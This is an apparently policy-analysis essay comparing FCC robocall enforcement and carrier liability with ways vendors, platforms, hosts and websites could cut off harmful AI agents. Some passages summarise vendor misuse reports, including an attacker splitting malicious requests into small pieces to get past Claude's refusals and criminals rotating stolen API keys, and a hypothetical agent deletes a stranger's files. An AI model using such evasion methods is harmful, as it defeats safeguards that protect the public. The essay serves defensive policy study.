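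Mexico IP stayed on the phone network longer than SK Teleco. The FCC banned it in October 2026 (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*), about 19 months after it began carrying the Walmart calls. Among other things, the FCC had accused it of submitting a falsified document when applying for phone numbers.

These cases show that owners can return, but not how often they do. In 2023 the FCC considered banning the people behind offending companies from the wider phone business. It decided not to, partly because it had little evidence and partly because a ban could harm innocent companies connected to the same person. It promised to reconsider if repeat offences increased, and now says its experience with the register shows a greater risk of evasion.

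### What a wrongful removal costs

If the FCC removes a legitimate company, that company's customers suffer too. A dental clinic that used it could no longer phone patients on other networks, except perhaps through a second provider. Carriers must still let 911 calls through, but the clinic might have only two business days to find a new phone company.

When a company is removed from the phone network, its customers might not get a warning. The FCC has proposed requiring the company to notify them, which suggests that current rules don't clearly require it. Downstream carriers may be able to identify these customers, but the FCC isn't sure that privacy law allows the carriers to contact them.

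The FCC has provisionally reinstated some of the companies it removed. In March 2026 it gave 35 of these a last chance to correct their filings. The reinstatements suggest that the FCC didn't consider every company it had removed dangerous enough to keep off the network. They don't prove that the original removals were mistakes, because the filings still lacked required information.

How quickly a company should be removed therefore depends on the reason. A company that keeps sending scam calls after repeated warnings exposes more people to fraud each week it stays connected. Waiting a few more weeks to remove a company that left a field blank probably harms nobody, while disconnecting it suddenly could do its customers serious harm. The current two-day deadline applies in both cases. The FCC is considering temporary suspensions and longer deadlines for large batches of removals, either of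 which would help.

### What is in force and what the FCC has proposed

The FCC's proposals of May and July 2026 would change most parts of this system. Some are draft rules, and others are questions the FCC wants comments on.

| Subject | In force | Draft rules | Questions for comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking suppliers | Reasonable and effective steps against a high volume of illegal traffic | Specific checks on owners, addresses, records and calls, with the aim of stopping all illegal calls | Whether to require credit checks |
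| Calls from abroad | Refuse calls showing a US number if the foreign company handing them over isn't in the register | Refuse all calls from unlisted foreign companies, whatever number they show | How to identify foreign companies that pose as domestic ones |
| Removal for serious violations | 10 days to respond | Five days | Whether to remove the worst offenders without a chance to respond first |
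| Return after removal | The company needs the consent of two FCC bureaus | Hold or reject suspicious filings before they appear in the register | Whether to ban owners and require a bank's guarantee |

Under the May proposals, a carrier would have to speak to at least one of a new supplier's owners or managers, confirm that the supplier's address is a real place of business, and compare its details with those of other suppliers. The carrier would then have to monitor the supplier's calls and cut the supplier off if it was likely to be sending illegal ones. The checks would begin at least a year after the FCC published the final rules.

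Such a comparison might have exposed Mexico IP, because it shared so much with SK Teleco. But honest small companies also share offices and software vendors, so a carrier that rejected every match would turn away some legitimate customers. Carriers would also be vetting companies that want to pay them, the same conflict of interest that weakened the existing duty.

The bank guarantee, called a letter of credit, avoids some of that conflict. A bank would examine the company before promising to cover its court-ordered penalties, and each new company would need a new letter. This idea seems the most likely to lengthen the set-up time in the table above. It would also raise costs for honest newcomers, so the FCC asks whether to limit the requirement to foreign companies or waive it for those that have operated for three years.

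The extension to calls with foreign numbers is a response to scams such as the "one-ring" call, in which a scammer rings a phone once from what appears to be a Caribbean number and hopes the victim will call back. The FCC expects more callers to use foreign numbers as carriers get better at stopping calls with false US numbers.

Deciding which companies are foreign is harder. The May proposals would define a foreign provider as one formed outside the US, even if it has a US office. A foreign operation could avoid that label by forming a company in the US, so the July proposals include a question about whether filers should disclose foreign parent companies and describe their US premises.

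The FCC has also begun to exclude companies on national security grounds. In December 2025 it ordered three Chinese telecommunications providers to explain why they should stay in the register, as Rupy (2025), in *FCC First National Security Cited for Removal From Robocall Mitigation Database*, describes. On 19 November 2026 it voted to bar multiple Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers, and gave both scam robocalls and espionage as reasons, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

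That vote was a decision rather than another proposal, but it covers only direct access to numbers. Phone companies without direct access can ordinarily get numbers from resellers, and they don't need their own numbers to carry other companies' calls. The ban may serve its security purpose, but its effect on robocalls will depend on how carefully those resellers check their customers.

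## Who could refuse service to a harmful agent

Cutting off a gateway provider can work because calls from abroad have to enter the US phone network through some American company. An agent's requests travel over the internet and have no such entry point. But most agents need a model, a computer to run on and a way to reach people or get paid, and the companies that supply these things can stop serving a harmful agent.

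### What each company sees and earns

| Company | What it can see | Whom it can cut off | How fast | What it earns from the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | The text going into and out of the model, and the account | The account holder, who may be a reseller | At once, after it notices | A charge for each unit of text, or a subscription |
| Agent platform, which runs agents for its customers | The operator's instructions and the agent's use of tools | One agent or one operator | At once, after it notices | Subscriptions or usage fees |
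| Cloud host | The account, the payment details and the traffic's volume and destination, but usually not what the software is doing | Everything on the rented machine | Minutes, though the operator can rent elsewhere | Rent for the machine |
| Payment network | The seller, the amount and the time | A seller, a card or a registered agent | Before a payment goes through | A fee on each payment |
| Web-traffic filter | Requests to its customers' websites | Any visitor it recognises, on many websites at once | From the next request | Fees from the websites |

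The agent platform is the closest match to a gateway provider. It takes tasks from operators the model vendor has never dealt with, and it can't serve those operators if vendors refuse its requests. The vendor resembles an originating provider when the operator is its direct customer, but the agent's messages don't pass through the vendor on their way to the victim.

Four of the five companies earn more when agents do more, so they have the same conflict of interest as carriers. The filter is the exception because the websites receiving the traffic pay for the filtering. A filter's decision can affect many websites at once. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its web crawlers as an ordinary browser, removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, and began blocking the disguised traffic for its customers. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misidentified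 the traffic.

Payment networks can stop an agent that spends money, but they are less useful against one that persuades a person to spend it. If a scam agent talks someone into buying gift cards, the payment looks like an ordinary purchase by the cardholder.

### What account closures have achieved

Model vendors have the longest public record of refusing service. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes bans on fraud networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to write scripts, translate, impersonate people and keep victims talking. Another banned network posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), its members typed some prompts themselves and left other work to an automated chatbot.

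Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity and that had enough detail to study. It found that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations, and that more of the attacks were running autonomously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including spying, data theft and online fraud.

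These cases show that vendors can find harmful customers without waiting for a victim to complain. They can also connect an account to other evidence. In one phishing case in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), phishing messages had reportedly come from the same email address used to register a ChatGPT account.

The cases don't show what share of harmful customers vendors catch. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, and a vendor can only discover offenders who use its own models. Many offenders use several models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may switch models at different stages of their work, so each vendor may see only a part that looks harmless. Offenders also return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that did so.

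Splitting up the work helps a malicious customer even when they use a single vendor. One Iranian developer of malware and phishing pages used free Claude accounts across 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less reliable when the developer broke the work into small pieces. A vendor is more likely to notice split work if it links related accounts, so it has good reason to investigate customers as well as filter individual requests.

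### Accounts that belong to someone else

Closing an account is less effective when the offender has stolen it. Software usually accesses a model with an API key, a secret string the vendor uses to identify which account to bill. Customers often leave keys exposed in public code or apps, and criminals search for them in bulk.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software tested keys and rotated between them so that its traffic blended in with the rightful owners'. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key, use it for free computing, and leave a false trail leading to its owner.

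Running an agent on a customer's stolen key is like placing scam calls through a hacked office phone system. The vendor should cancel the key but keep serving the customer, who is a victim. Faster cancellation does little against someone who rotates keys. If an offender needs a day to replace a key that lasts three weeks, cancellation keeps them offline less than 5% of the time, and almost never if they have other working keys ready.

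Unauthorised resellers also use stolen keys to sell cheap access to well-known models, replacing each key as it stops working. The vendor can see who owns the key, but only the reseller knows who is using it. The buyers may be victims too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called discounted Claude access, but secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model and stole their Claude credentials.

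### When websites turn agents away

A website can refuse any agent it can recognise, whatever model the agent runs on. Amazon has tested this power further than most, against agents that nobody accuses of fraud.

On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store. Customers who had sent Muse to shop there saw a popup warning that an unauthorised agent was breaching Amazon's conditions of use. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complains that Muse appears to store customers' login details, though Meta said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, so Amazon evidently found some way to recognise it without its cooperation.

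Going to court has been harder. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back navigation instructions. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay out of the parts of the site that need a login. Perplexity chose not to add a label to the assistant's requests that would have let Amazon block them.

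Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal anti-hacking law and California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended that order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

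The anti-hacking law applies to a person or company that "accesses" a computer. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that, on the evidence so far, the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, because the assistant is a tool, not a person, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

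The ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary order, and the answer could change if Perplexity turned out to have more control over the assistant. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so Amazon remains without its preliminary order. Amazon is continuing the lawsuit with an amended complaint, filed eleven days later, that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

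Other websites can stop an agent sooner with a technical block than with a lawsuit. But a block depends on telling agents from people, and a fraudster has more reason than Meta or Perplexity to make that difficult.

The dispute also shows why a gatekeeper's motives matter. Perplexity says Amazon is protecting its advertising and its efforts to sell shoppers more expensive goods. Amazon objects that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, and it has shopping agents of its own. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* describes one, Buy For Me, that buys from other companies' websites. Amazon may also have real security concerns, but outsiders can't easily separate them from its commercial interests.

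By contrast, Shopify, which provides online stores for many merchants, welcomed Muse (Goswami, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, 2026). Amazon reportedly plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too (TechSpot, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026). Letting each website decide allows for these differences, but it also means an agent that cheats customers on one site can continue on another.

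### Models that no vendor can switch off

The main limit on refusing service is that an operator can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no vendor has an account to close or a log to search.

A consultant, probably working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to write software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system can compile a dossier on any phone number without a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped Claude from helping with further development. But the system runs on local models in Mali, so the ban did not affect its operation.

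The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, so refusing an attacker a dangerous capability gives defenders only that much time. Refusing to help with a romance scam may give them none, because older models already write convincing messages.

Some offenders still try hard to get access to hosted models. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked. The group evidently thought the best closed models were worth this effort, so vendors' refusals do deprive offenders of something they value.

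It is hard to know how many offenders have already switched to open-weight models, because most evidence of misuse comes from vendors and doesn't cover offenders who run everything locally. Phone scammers who moved to SIM boxes had to buy equipment and keep it in the United States, where police could find it. An operator who switches to an open-weight model can keep the computer anywhere, and the model may be only a few months behind the newest. We should therefore expect these offenders to switch more readily than phone scammers did, at least for work that doesn't need the newest model.

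They would still depend on other companies:

- **Cloud hosts.** The largest open-weight models need a server with several expensive chips, which many operators would rent. A smaller model can run on a good desktop computer.
- **Communication services.** A scam agent needs email, phone or social media accounts to reach victims.
- **Payment services.** The operator has to collect the money somehow, though cryptocurrency avoids the card networks.
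- **Websites and their filters.** An attack on a website has to reach it, whichever model chose the target.

Hosts are the most obvious alternative to vendors for refusing service, and offenders already use them. One data thief in Anthropic's report rented ten Amazon cloud machines to search 1.8 million Android apps for exposed passwords and keys. The Russian espionage group in the same report used disposable servers to deliver malware. A host can shut down a server quickly, but it usually sees only that a customer is running software, and operators who use disposable servers expect to lose them.

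### One scam agent, from notice to refusal

The FCC's procedure against phone companies could be adapted to agents. Suppose a romance-scam agent talks to victims on a dating site. Its operator built it on an agent platform, which buys model access from two vendors. A victim reports the scam, the police plant distinctive text in a reply, and a search of one vendor's logs leads to the platform's account. The procedure might then run like this:

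1. **Notice.** The police give the platform the planted text and the time the agent read it, through the vendor.
2. **Pause.** The platform finds the agent, suspends it within an hour and preserves its logs.
3. **Report.** Within 48 hours, the platform reports what it knows about the operator, whether someone had stolen the account, and what other agents the operator runs.
4. **Review.** The operator can challenge the suspension before someone independent of the platform and the vendor, who decides within 14 days.
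5. **Refusal.** If the platform doesn't report, or keeps hosting the same scam, both vendors stop accepting its requests until it fixes the problem.

The FCC gives a phone company 48 hours after a notice to reduce illegal traffic, which would be too slow for a harmful AI agent. In one intrusion that Anthropic studied, the attacker went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A one-hour deadline would leave no time to hear the operator's side, so the first step should be a suspension that the platform can reverse. A dating coach suspended by mistake would lose a few days' business, but deleting the account might destroy years of work.

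The last step is the most powerful and the most dangerous, because it gives the platform a strong reason to check its customers but also cuts off every honest business that uses the platform. Vendors should therefore give those businesses time to move, unless the platform itself is part of the fraud.

Most of this could happen today if the companies involved cooperated. The first vendor can stop serving the platform under its own terms. It can also warn the second vendor, and Anthropic says it shares findings with other companies where appropriate, but nobody can make the second vendor act. The FCC can order every carrier directly downstream to block a phone company's traffic, but no US agency has equivalent power over model vendors, cloud hosts, payment networks and websites together. The Federal Trade Commission can sue many of them for unfair or deceptive practices, but that is much slower.

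The second vendor might not recognise the platform if it bought access under another name. A register of platforms could help. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) includes registration among the foundations of a safe open network of agents, along with common protocols, vetting of resources, and governance. Registering the companies that resell model access would be far less work than registering every agent, since many agents exist for only a few seconds. But as with the FCC's provider register, a banned owner could register a new company.

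Appeals matter more for agents than for phone companies because the evidence is often weaker. A search for planted text can match the wrong session, and a stolen key leads investigators to the wrong customer. Vendors may offer their own appeals, but a company reviewing its own ban has little reason to admit a mistake, especially if the banned customer is also a competitor.

### Checking customers in advance

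Vendors and hosts could also check customers before serving them, as banks do. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked some developers for government ID before giving them access to certain advanced models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who buy through resellers.

Criminals can defeat these checks. The group that attacked thirty AI companies also ran a system for mass-producing accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces. It rented home internet addresses, paid services to solve the puzzles that screen out bots, and automated the identity checks. In a separate scheme, it sent victims to fake verification pages that relayed the real check. Each victim proved their identity, and the group then took over the verified session. An investigator tracing an account verified this way would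 find the victim, who had done nothing wrong.

Even an accurate check would turn away many honest people. Suppose a vendor has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are criminals. If its check stops 80% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 1% of everyone else, it turns away 800 criminals and 9,990 honest customers. These numbers are invented, but when criminals are rare, it is hard to avoid rejecting many more honest customers than criminals. The people rejected would often lack standard documents or come from countries that the vendor's verification service handles badly.

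Identity checks also put privacy at risk. A vendor that checks passports can link its logs to people's legal names, and a thief who breaks into its systems gets both. Keeping the identity records at a separate company, much as China divides them between two agencies, would reduce that risk.

Checking customers who rent computing power is less intrusive because the host doesn't need to read what they write, but it is hard to decide which customers to check. A rule for those who rent enough chips to run the largest models would affect few people, but would miss a scammer whose small model fits on one chip. A rule broad enough to catch the scammer would also cover students and hobbyists. Either rule would push some offenders towards hosts in countries that don't require checks.

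Checks would also strengthen the largest companies, which can afford compliance staff and would gain more grounds for deciding who may use the most capable models. They already make some of these decisions by country. Anthropic banned 16 accounts linked to Iranian security bodies partly for surveillance and partly because it doesn't offer Claude in Iran. Few people would object to that ban, but the country rule also excludes dissidents in Iran.

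The case for identity checks is therefore strongest for platforms, resellers, and customers whose agents contact large numbers of strangers. Platforms and resellers are fewer in number than customers and already deal with vendors as businesses, and one careless platform can admit thousands of bad operators. Someone asking a chatbot for a recipe poses too little risk to justify an identity check.

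Vendors could also issue keys that expire quickly, work only from the customer's own machines and have a spending limit, which would make stolen keys much less useful. This wouldn't require identity documents from customers. Much of the abuse in Anthropic's report used keys stolen from legitimate businesses, and a passport check on those businesses wouldn't have stopped it.

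## Who pays for illegal calls

Under US law, the person who makes an illegal call is mostly responsible for it, but that person is often unknown, overseas or unable to pay. Carriers are easier to find, but whether a carrier has to pay usually depends on what it knew about the calls. A traceback can therefore matter in court even if it never identifies the caller.

### What each party must have known

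Three sets of federal rules matter most. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restricts robocalls, and the Truth in Caller ID Act forbids deceptive spoofing. The Telemarketing Sales Rule, which the FTC enforces, covers sales calls and the companies that help others make them. The FCC also imposes duties on carriers.

| Party | Rule | What it must have known or intended |
|---|---|---|
| Caller who plays a recorded message | TCPA | Nothing, if the recipient hadn't consented |
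| Caller who displays a false number | Truth in Caller ID Act | That the number was misleading, with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value |
| Business that hired the caller | TCPA | Depends mainly on how far it controlled the caller |
| Business or carrier that gave a telemarketer substantial assistance | Telemarketing Sales Rule | That the telemarketer was breaking the rule, or it deliberately avoided finding out |
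| Carrier closely involved in placing a call | TCPA | Courts weigh all the circumstances, including whether it knowingly allowed unlawful use |
| Originating provider | FCC rules | Nothing. It must take effective steps to keep its customers from making illegal calls |
| Gateway or later carrier | FCC blocking rules | Nothing beyond the FCC's notice, which triggers the duty to act |

A robocaller can break the TCPA without meaning to, but if the violation is intentional, the FCC can add a penalty and has four years to act instead of one.

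A spoofing violation requires proof of a bad purpose. In its letter about the Blue-Grace calls, the FCC defines intent to defraud as knowingly making a false statement about something important in order to deceive. The victim doesn't have to fall for it. The FCC inferred the intent from the calls themselves, because it could see no honest reason for the callers to display Blue-Grace's number while pretending to work in its IT department. It attributed the violations to the callers, but nobody had identified them, so the FCC couldn't fine anyone for the spoofing.

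A business that pays an independent contractor to make its calls may escape liability under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). Some of these businesses can still be liable under the Telemarketing Sales Rule. In a case against the satellite television company Dish Network, a federal court treated payments to dealers as substantial assistance because the dealers' telemarketing broke the rule and Dish had allegedly known or avoided knowing. The same reasoning could apply to companies that bought leads from the car-warranty robocallers.

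### How notices change a carrier's position

Deliberately avoiding knowledge is worse than carelessness. A carrier that never examines its traffic may only be careless, but one that learns a customer is probably sending scam calls and decides not to ask questions is deliberately avoiding knowledge.

One traceback request is weak evidence against a carrier, since any large carrier will sometimes carry a scam call. After ten requests about the same customer, the carrier can't plausibly say it had no reason to investigate that customer. The pattern of requests therefore matters more than the total. A carrier that received 300 requests about 300 different customers, and dropped every one of those customers, would have a good defence.

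State officials also send their own notices. In December 2025 the State AG Task Force (2025), a joint effort by state attorneys general, wrote to the large carrier Inteliquent about illegal robocalls. The task force listed federal laws that states can enforce and said it regularly reviews traceback data. If similar calls continue, Inteliquent will find it harder to claim that it didn't know about them.

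### The case against Avid Telecom

In May 2023, 48 states and the District of Columbia sued Avid Telecom, an Arizona internet-calling company, along with its owner, Michael Lansky, and a vice president, Stacey Reeves. According to Communications Litigation Today's *48 States, D.C. Sue Avid for 'Facilitating' Illegal Robocall Traffic* (2023), the states alleged that the Industry Traceback Group had sent Avid more than 329 notifications about illegal robocalls. The states also alleged that Avid carried nearly 25 billion calls between December 2018 and January 2023, Courthouse News reports. If the notifications covered the same period, Avid received about three every two weeks.

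Avid denies that it knowingly carried illegal calls. In its formal answer, summarised in Communications Litigation Today's *Avid Executives Deny They Facilitated Illegal Robocall Traffic on Their VoIP Network* (2024), Avid argues that 329 traces among billions of calls could not have put it on notice. It calls a traceback "nothing more than a request" from a private group with no authority to decide whether a call is legal. It also says that it never initiated calls or chose their content, and that it blocked more than 2.3 billion calls in 2022.

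Avid's argument from proportion is weak. It received roughly one notification for every 76 million calls, but the group traces single calls as examples of much larger campaigns. A traceback request isn't a legal finding, as Avid says, but the states only need the requests to show that Avid had reason to investigate, and a private group's warning can show that. The blocked calls are better evidence of good faith, though they don't show whether Avid acted against the customers named in the traces.

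Avid had already asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona to dismiss the case, but in May 2024 the court let all the claims proceed (*State of Arizona v. Michael D Lansky L.L.C*, 2024). When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling shows what conduct could make a carrier liable, but not whether Avid engaged in it.

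The court set a low threshold for substantial assistance, requiring only a connection between the carrier's help and the telemarketer's violations. The states said the carrier, Avid, had supplied customers with phone numbers, dialling software and lists of people to call. The court also accepted that a carrier can be so involved in a call that the law treats the carrier as having initiated it. One factor is whether the carrier knowingly let customers use its service unlawfully.

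Avid argued that it couldn't be guilty of spoofing because it had no technical means of changing a caller's number. But the Truth in Caller ID Act also covers anyone who knowingly, even if indirectly, causes a false number to appear. The states alleged that Avid had carried calls showing obviously false police, government and company numbers, and that several parties had warned it.

The court postponed ruling on Avid's most important defence, that it was a common carrier. Common carriers, which carry anyone's messages without shaping the content, are generally exempt from the TCPA. Whether Avid was one depends on its dealings with its customers, and the two sides hadn't yet exchanged evidence about those dealings.

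The states accuse Avid of more than ignoring notices. They say it sold thousands of phone numbers to a robocaller named John Spiller, set up his account so that he could keep calling if the FCC shut down his business, and hid him from the Industry Traceback Group. Spiller testified that Lansky personally helped with the content of his messages. If the states prove this, they will hardly need the notices to show that Avid knew about the illegal calls, so the court may never decide how much a carrier's liability can rest on notices alone.

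Lansky and Reeves may have to pay personally if they took part in the violations or directed them. The states also tried to make Lansky liable for all of the company's debts by arguing that he had used its money as his own. Their examples included a payment to a DNA-testing company and lodging for a bachelor party. The court found these purchases too few and too small to support the claim, but let the states add to it.

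More than three years after the states sued, the two sides were still gathering evidence. *COMPLIANCE WITH THE ESI ORDER IS A MUST* (2026), a post on the legal blog TCPAWorld, describes a ruling ordering Reeves to hand over documents properly or state that she had none. On 14 July 2026, the court refused to let Avid question Maryland's representatives under oath (The Dame, *DISCOVERY DENIED!*, TCPAWorld, 2026). Avid can already question four lead states, and the court reasoned that the facts about Avid's conduct and knowledge are the same for every state.

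According to TCPAWorld, the states are seeking hundreds of trillions of dollars in penalties, more than the world economy produces in a year. Avid told the court in June 2024 that it had been out of business for nearly a year. Even if the states win, they are unlikely to collect more than a small fraction of the penalties. The more useful results might be a ban on Lansky and Reeves working in the industry and a precedent that worries other carriers.

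### Why the fines go unpaid

In its December 2025 report to Congress, the FCC lists ten unpaid fines for robocall and spoofing violations that it has referred to the Justice Department since 2018. Two of them, for the car-warranty calls and for Steve Kramer's fake Biden calls, come to about $306 million, yet the government collected nothing for such violations in 2024. (Lingo's settlement that year concerned the call-signing rules, so it falls outside this count.)

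Spiller and the car-warranty group are both on the list, and the states describe both as Avid's customers in their complaint. The FCC identified and fined these callers but did not collect the fines, which helps explain why the states sued their carrier.

The fines go unpaid mainly because an FCC fine isn't binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains what happens if the recipient ignores it. The Justice Department has five years from the date of the order to sue, and must then prove the whole case to a jury, which owes no deference to the FCC's findings. In the meantime, the recipient owes no interest and faces no penalty for not paying. The FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against the recipient in its other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment.

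The Justice Department may decide that a case isn't worth its time, especially if the defendant is abroad or has hidden the money. Late referrals from the FCC make this worse. The FCC fined the telemarketer Kenneth Moser in 2020 but didn't refer the case until March 2023, when more than two of the five years had passed. It has since become faster, and referred Kramer's case about two months after fining him.

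Four of the ten orders date from 2018 and 2020, so the deadline for suing over them had passed by the end of 2025. The FCC's list doesn't show which cases the Justice Department took to court, but the department sued over at least one of the ten orders, the one against Scott Rhodes, in Montana. It has until August 2028 to sue over the car-warranty fine, but collecting from a group based partly abroad would be hard.

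### The Supreme Court's ruling on juries

For two years it was unclear whether the FCC could keep issuing fines in this way. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud through its own proceedings, because the Constitution guarantees a jury trial in such cases. AT&T and Verizon then used the same argument against FCC fines of about $57 million and $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The FCC uses the same procedure for robocall fines.

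One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine, while another upheld Verizon's. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution requires a jury before a court finally settles someone's legal obligations, and that an FCC order doesn't settle them. The Securities and Exchange Commission could collect its penalties by garnishing wages, whereas the FCC cannot enforce its own fines.

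The FCC keeps its power to issue fines only because it can't make anyone pay them. AT&T and Verizon had paid under protest before they appealed. In his dissent, Justice Thomas said the companies had believed in good faith that they had to pay, and he would have returned their money. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department to sue. Large carriers still have to consider their reputations and the cost of a trial, but these matter much less to a robocaller who plans to disappear.

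### Private lawsuits

People who receive illegal robocalls can also sue. The TCPA entitles them to $500 per call or their actual loss, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the amount if the defendant broke the law wilfully or knowingly. To sue over sales calls that break the Do Not Call rules, a person must have received more than one within 12 months from or on behalf of the same business. In a class action, one illegal robocall to each of 100,000 people adds up to at least $50 million.

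Rupy complains that lawyers have long abused this right to seek enormous payouts from businesses that are trying to obey a complicated law. Congress passed the TCPA in 1991 to stop sales calls from interrupting family dinners, and he thinks it is the wrong tool against criminals who ignore it. His evidence of abuse includes reports from the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which advocates for businesses that face these lawsuits.

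Consumer advocates such as the National Consumer Law Center reply that people need the right to sue because government agencies can't pursue every unlawful caller, and that many defendants are real companies that called people without consent or hired someone who did. I think this is the better argument. Rupy is right that a $500 claim won't deter a scammer whom nobody can find, but telemarketers make a large share of unwanted calls, and many of them sell for companies that can be identified and can pay. Weakening private lawsuits would protect those companies without making fraudsters easier to catch.

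Businesses use private lawsuits too. Rupy cites cases that Marriott, Amazon and Capital One brought against people who had abused their brands. Capital One filed its case in May 2026 against ten unnamed defendants, so it will have to identify them before it can collect anything.

Suing a carrier is harder than suing a telemarketer. Carriers often get such cases dismissed by arguing that they didn't make the calls or that they are common carriers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Court Says Voice Service Providers "Mey" Face TCPA Liability* (2021). In *Mey v. All Access Telecom, Inc*, a federal judge in West Virginia rejected both arguments at an early stage and let Diana Mey's proposed class action continue. The defendants included Bandwidth, CenturyLink and Inteliquent, so such suits aren't limited to obscure firms.

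A Texas man named Aguilar made a similar claim against Bandwidth, saying that in January 2023 he began receiving illegal robocalls about car warranties, solar panels and other products. Bandwidth and another carrier, Onvoy, replied that they "merely route communications" to the next provider (Communications Litigation Today, *Onvoy Bandwidth Move to Dismiss Plaintiffs 4 TCPA Claims With Prejudice*, 2024). This defence is most convincing for a carrier in the middle of the route that has had no warnings, and much weaker for an originating provider that has received repeated traces about the same customer.

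Courts have a good reason to require knowledge or close involvement before holding a carrier liable. Suppose a carrier earns a tenth of a cent on a call and would owe $500 if the call were illegal. The carrier would lose money on average if more than one call in 500,000 led to a payment. If carriers were liable for every illegal call, whatever they knew, many would refuse small or unfamiliar customers, most of whom are honest.

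### Whether victims get anything from carriers

There is little sign that fraud victims recover money from carriers. FCC fines go to the US Treasury, and Lingo's settlement paid the government, not the voters who received the calls. The Avid case has produced no payments, and the 2021 ruling in Mey's case let her claims continue but awarded her nothing.

The laws also serve fraud victims poorly. Call recipients generally can't sue under the Truth in Caller ID Act, the law most directly aimed at deceptive spoofing. The TCPA lets them sue over robocalls, but someone who lost $20,000 to a live scammer may not have received a robocall. A victim who did would still have to show that the carrier was involved closely enough to share responsibility.

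Many victims couldn't name the carrier, because they can't request a trace. A victim could sue an unnamed caller, as Capital One did, and ask the court for permission to subpoena the Industry Traceback Group's records. Few lawyers would take such a case over one person's loss when the trace might lead to a company that no longer exists.

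## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

Most illegal phone calls involve someone who meant to deceive. When an AI agent causes harm, there may be no such person, because several companies can each take reasonable care and still cause damage together. Even a trace that identifies all of them may not settle who has to pay.

### One deleted folder

A Californian furniture maker tells its purchasing agent to find cheaper oak. A software developer built the agent, which runs on a vendor's model. The purchasing agent hires a research agent from a market-research firm and asks it to collect current price lists and remove the old ones. The old lists are in the furniture maker's files, but the request doesn't make that clear.

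The research agent follows a link on a timber dealer's website to an online folder. The folder belongs to Ruth, a retired carpenter, who once shared it with the dealer and left it open for anyone with the link to edit. Before removing anything, the agent runs a file-management tool in preview mode, which should only list the files to be deleted, but a bug causes the tool to delete them. Ruth loses twenty years of family photographs and furniture drawings, and pays a data-recovery company $3,000 to get half of them back.

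Suppose the trace goes perfectly. The storage service's records lead Ruth to the research firm, and the firm's records identify the furniture maker, the model and the tool. She has now found five companies, each of which can blame the others. Unlike in the New Hampshire robocalls, nobody set out to deceive anyone.

### Why negligence is hard to prove

Ruth's obvious claim is negligence. Under California's general rule, as the state Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Ruth would have to show that a company was careless and that its carelessness caused her loss.

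| Company | What Ruth could call careless | Its likely answer | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | It let its agent hire others unsupervised | It had told the agent to use reputable firms | The agent's instructions, and what it checked before hiring |
| Agent developer | Its agent writes ambiguous requests | Such requests had never caused harm | The request itself, test results and earlier complaints |
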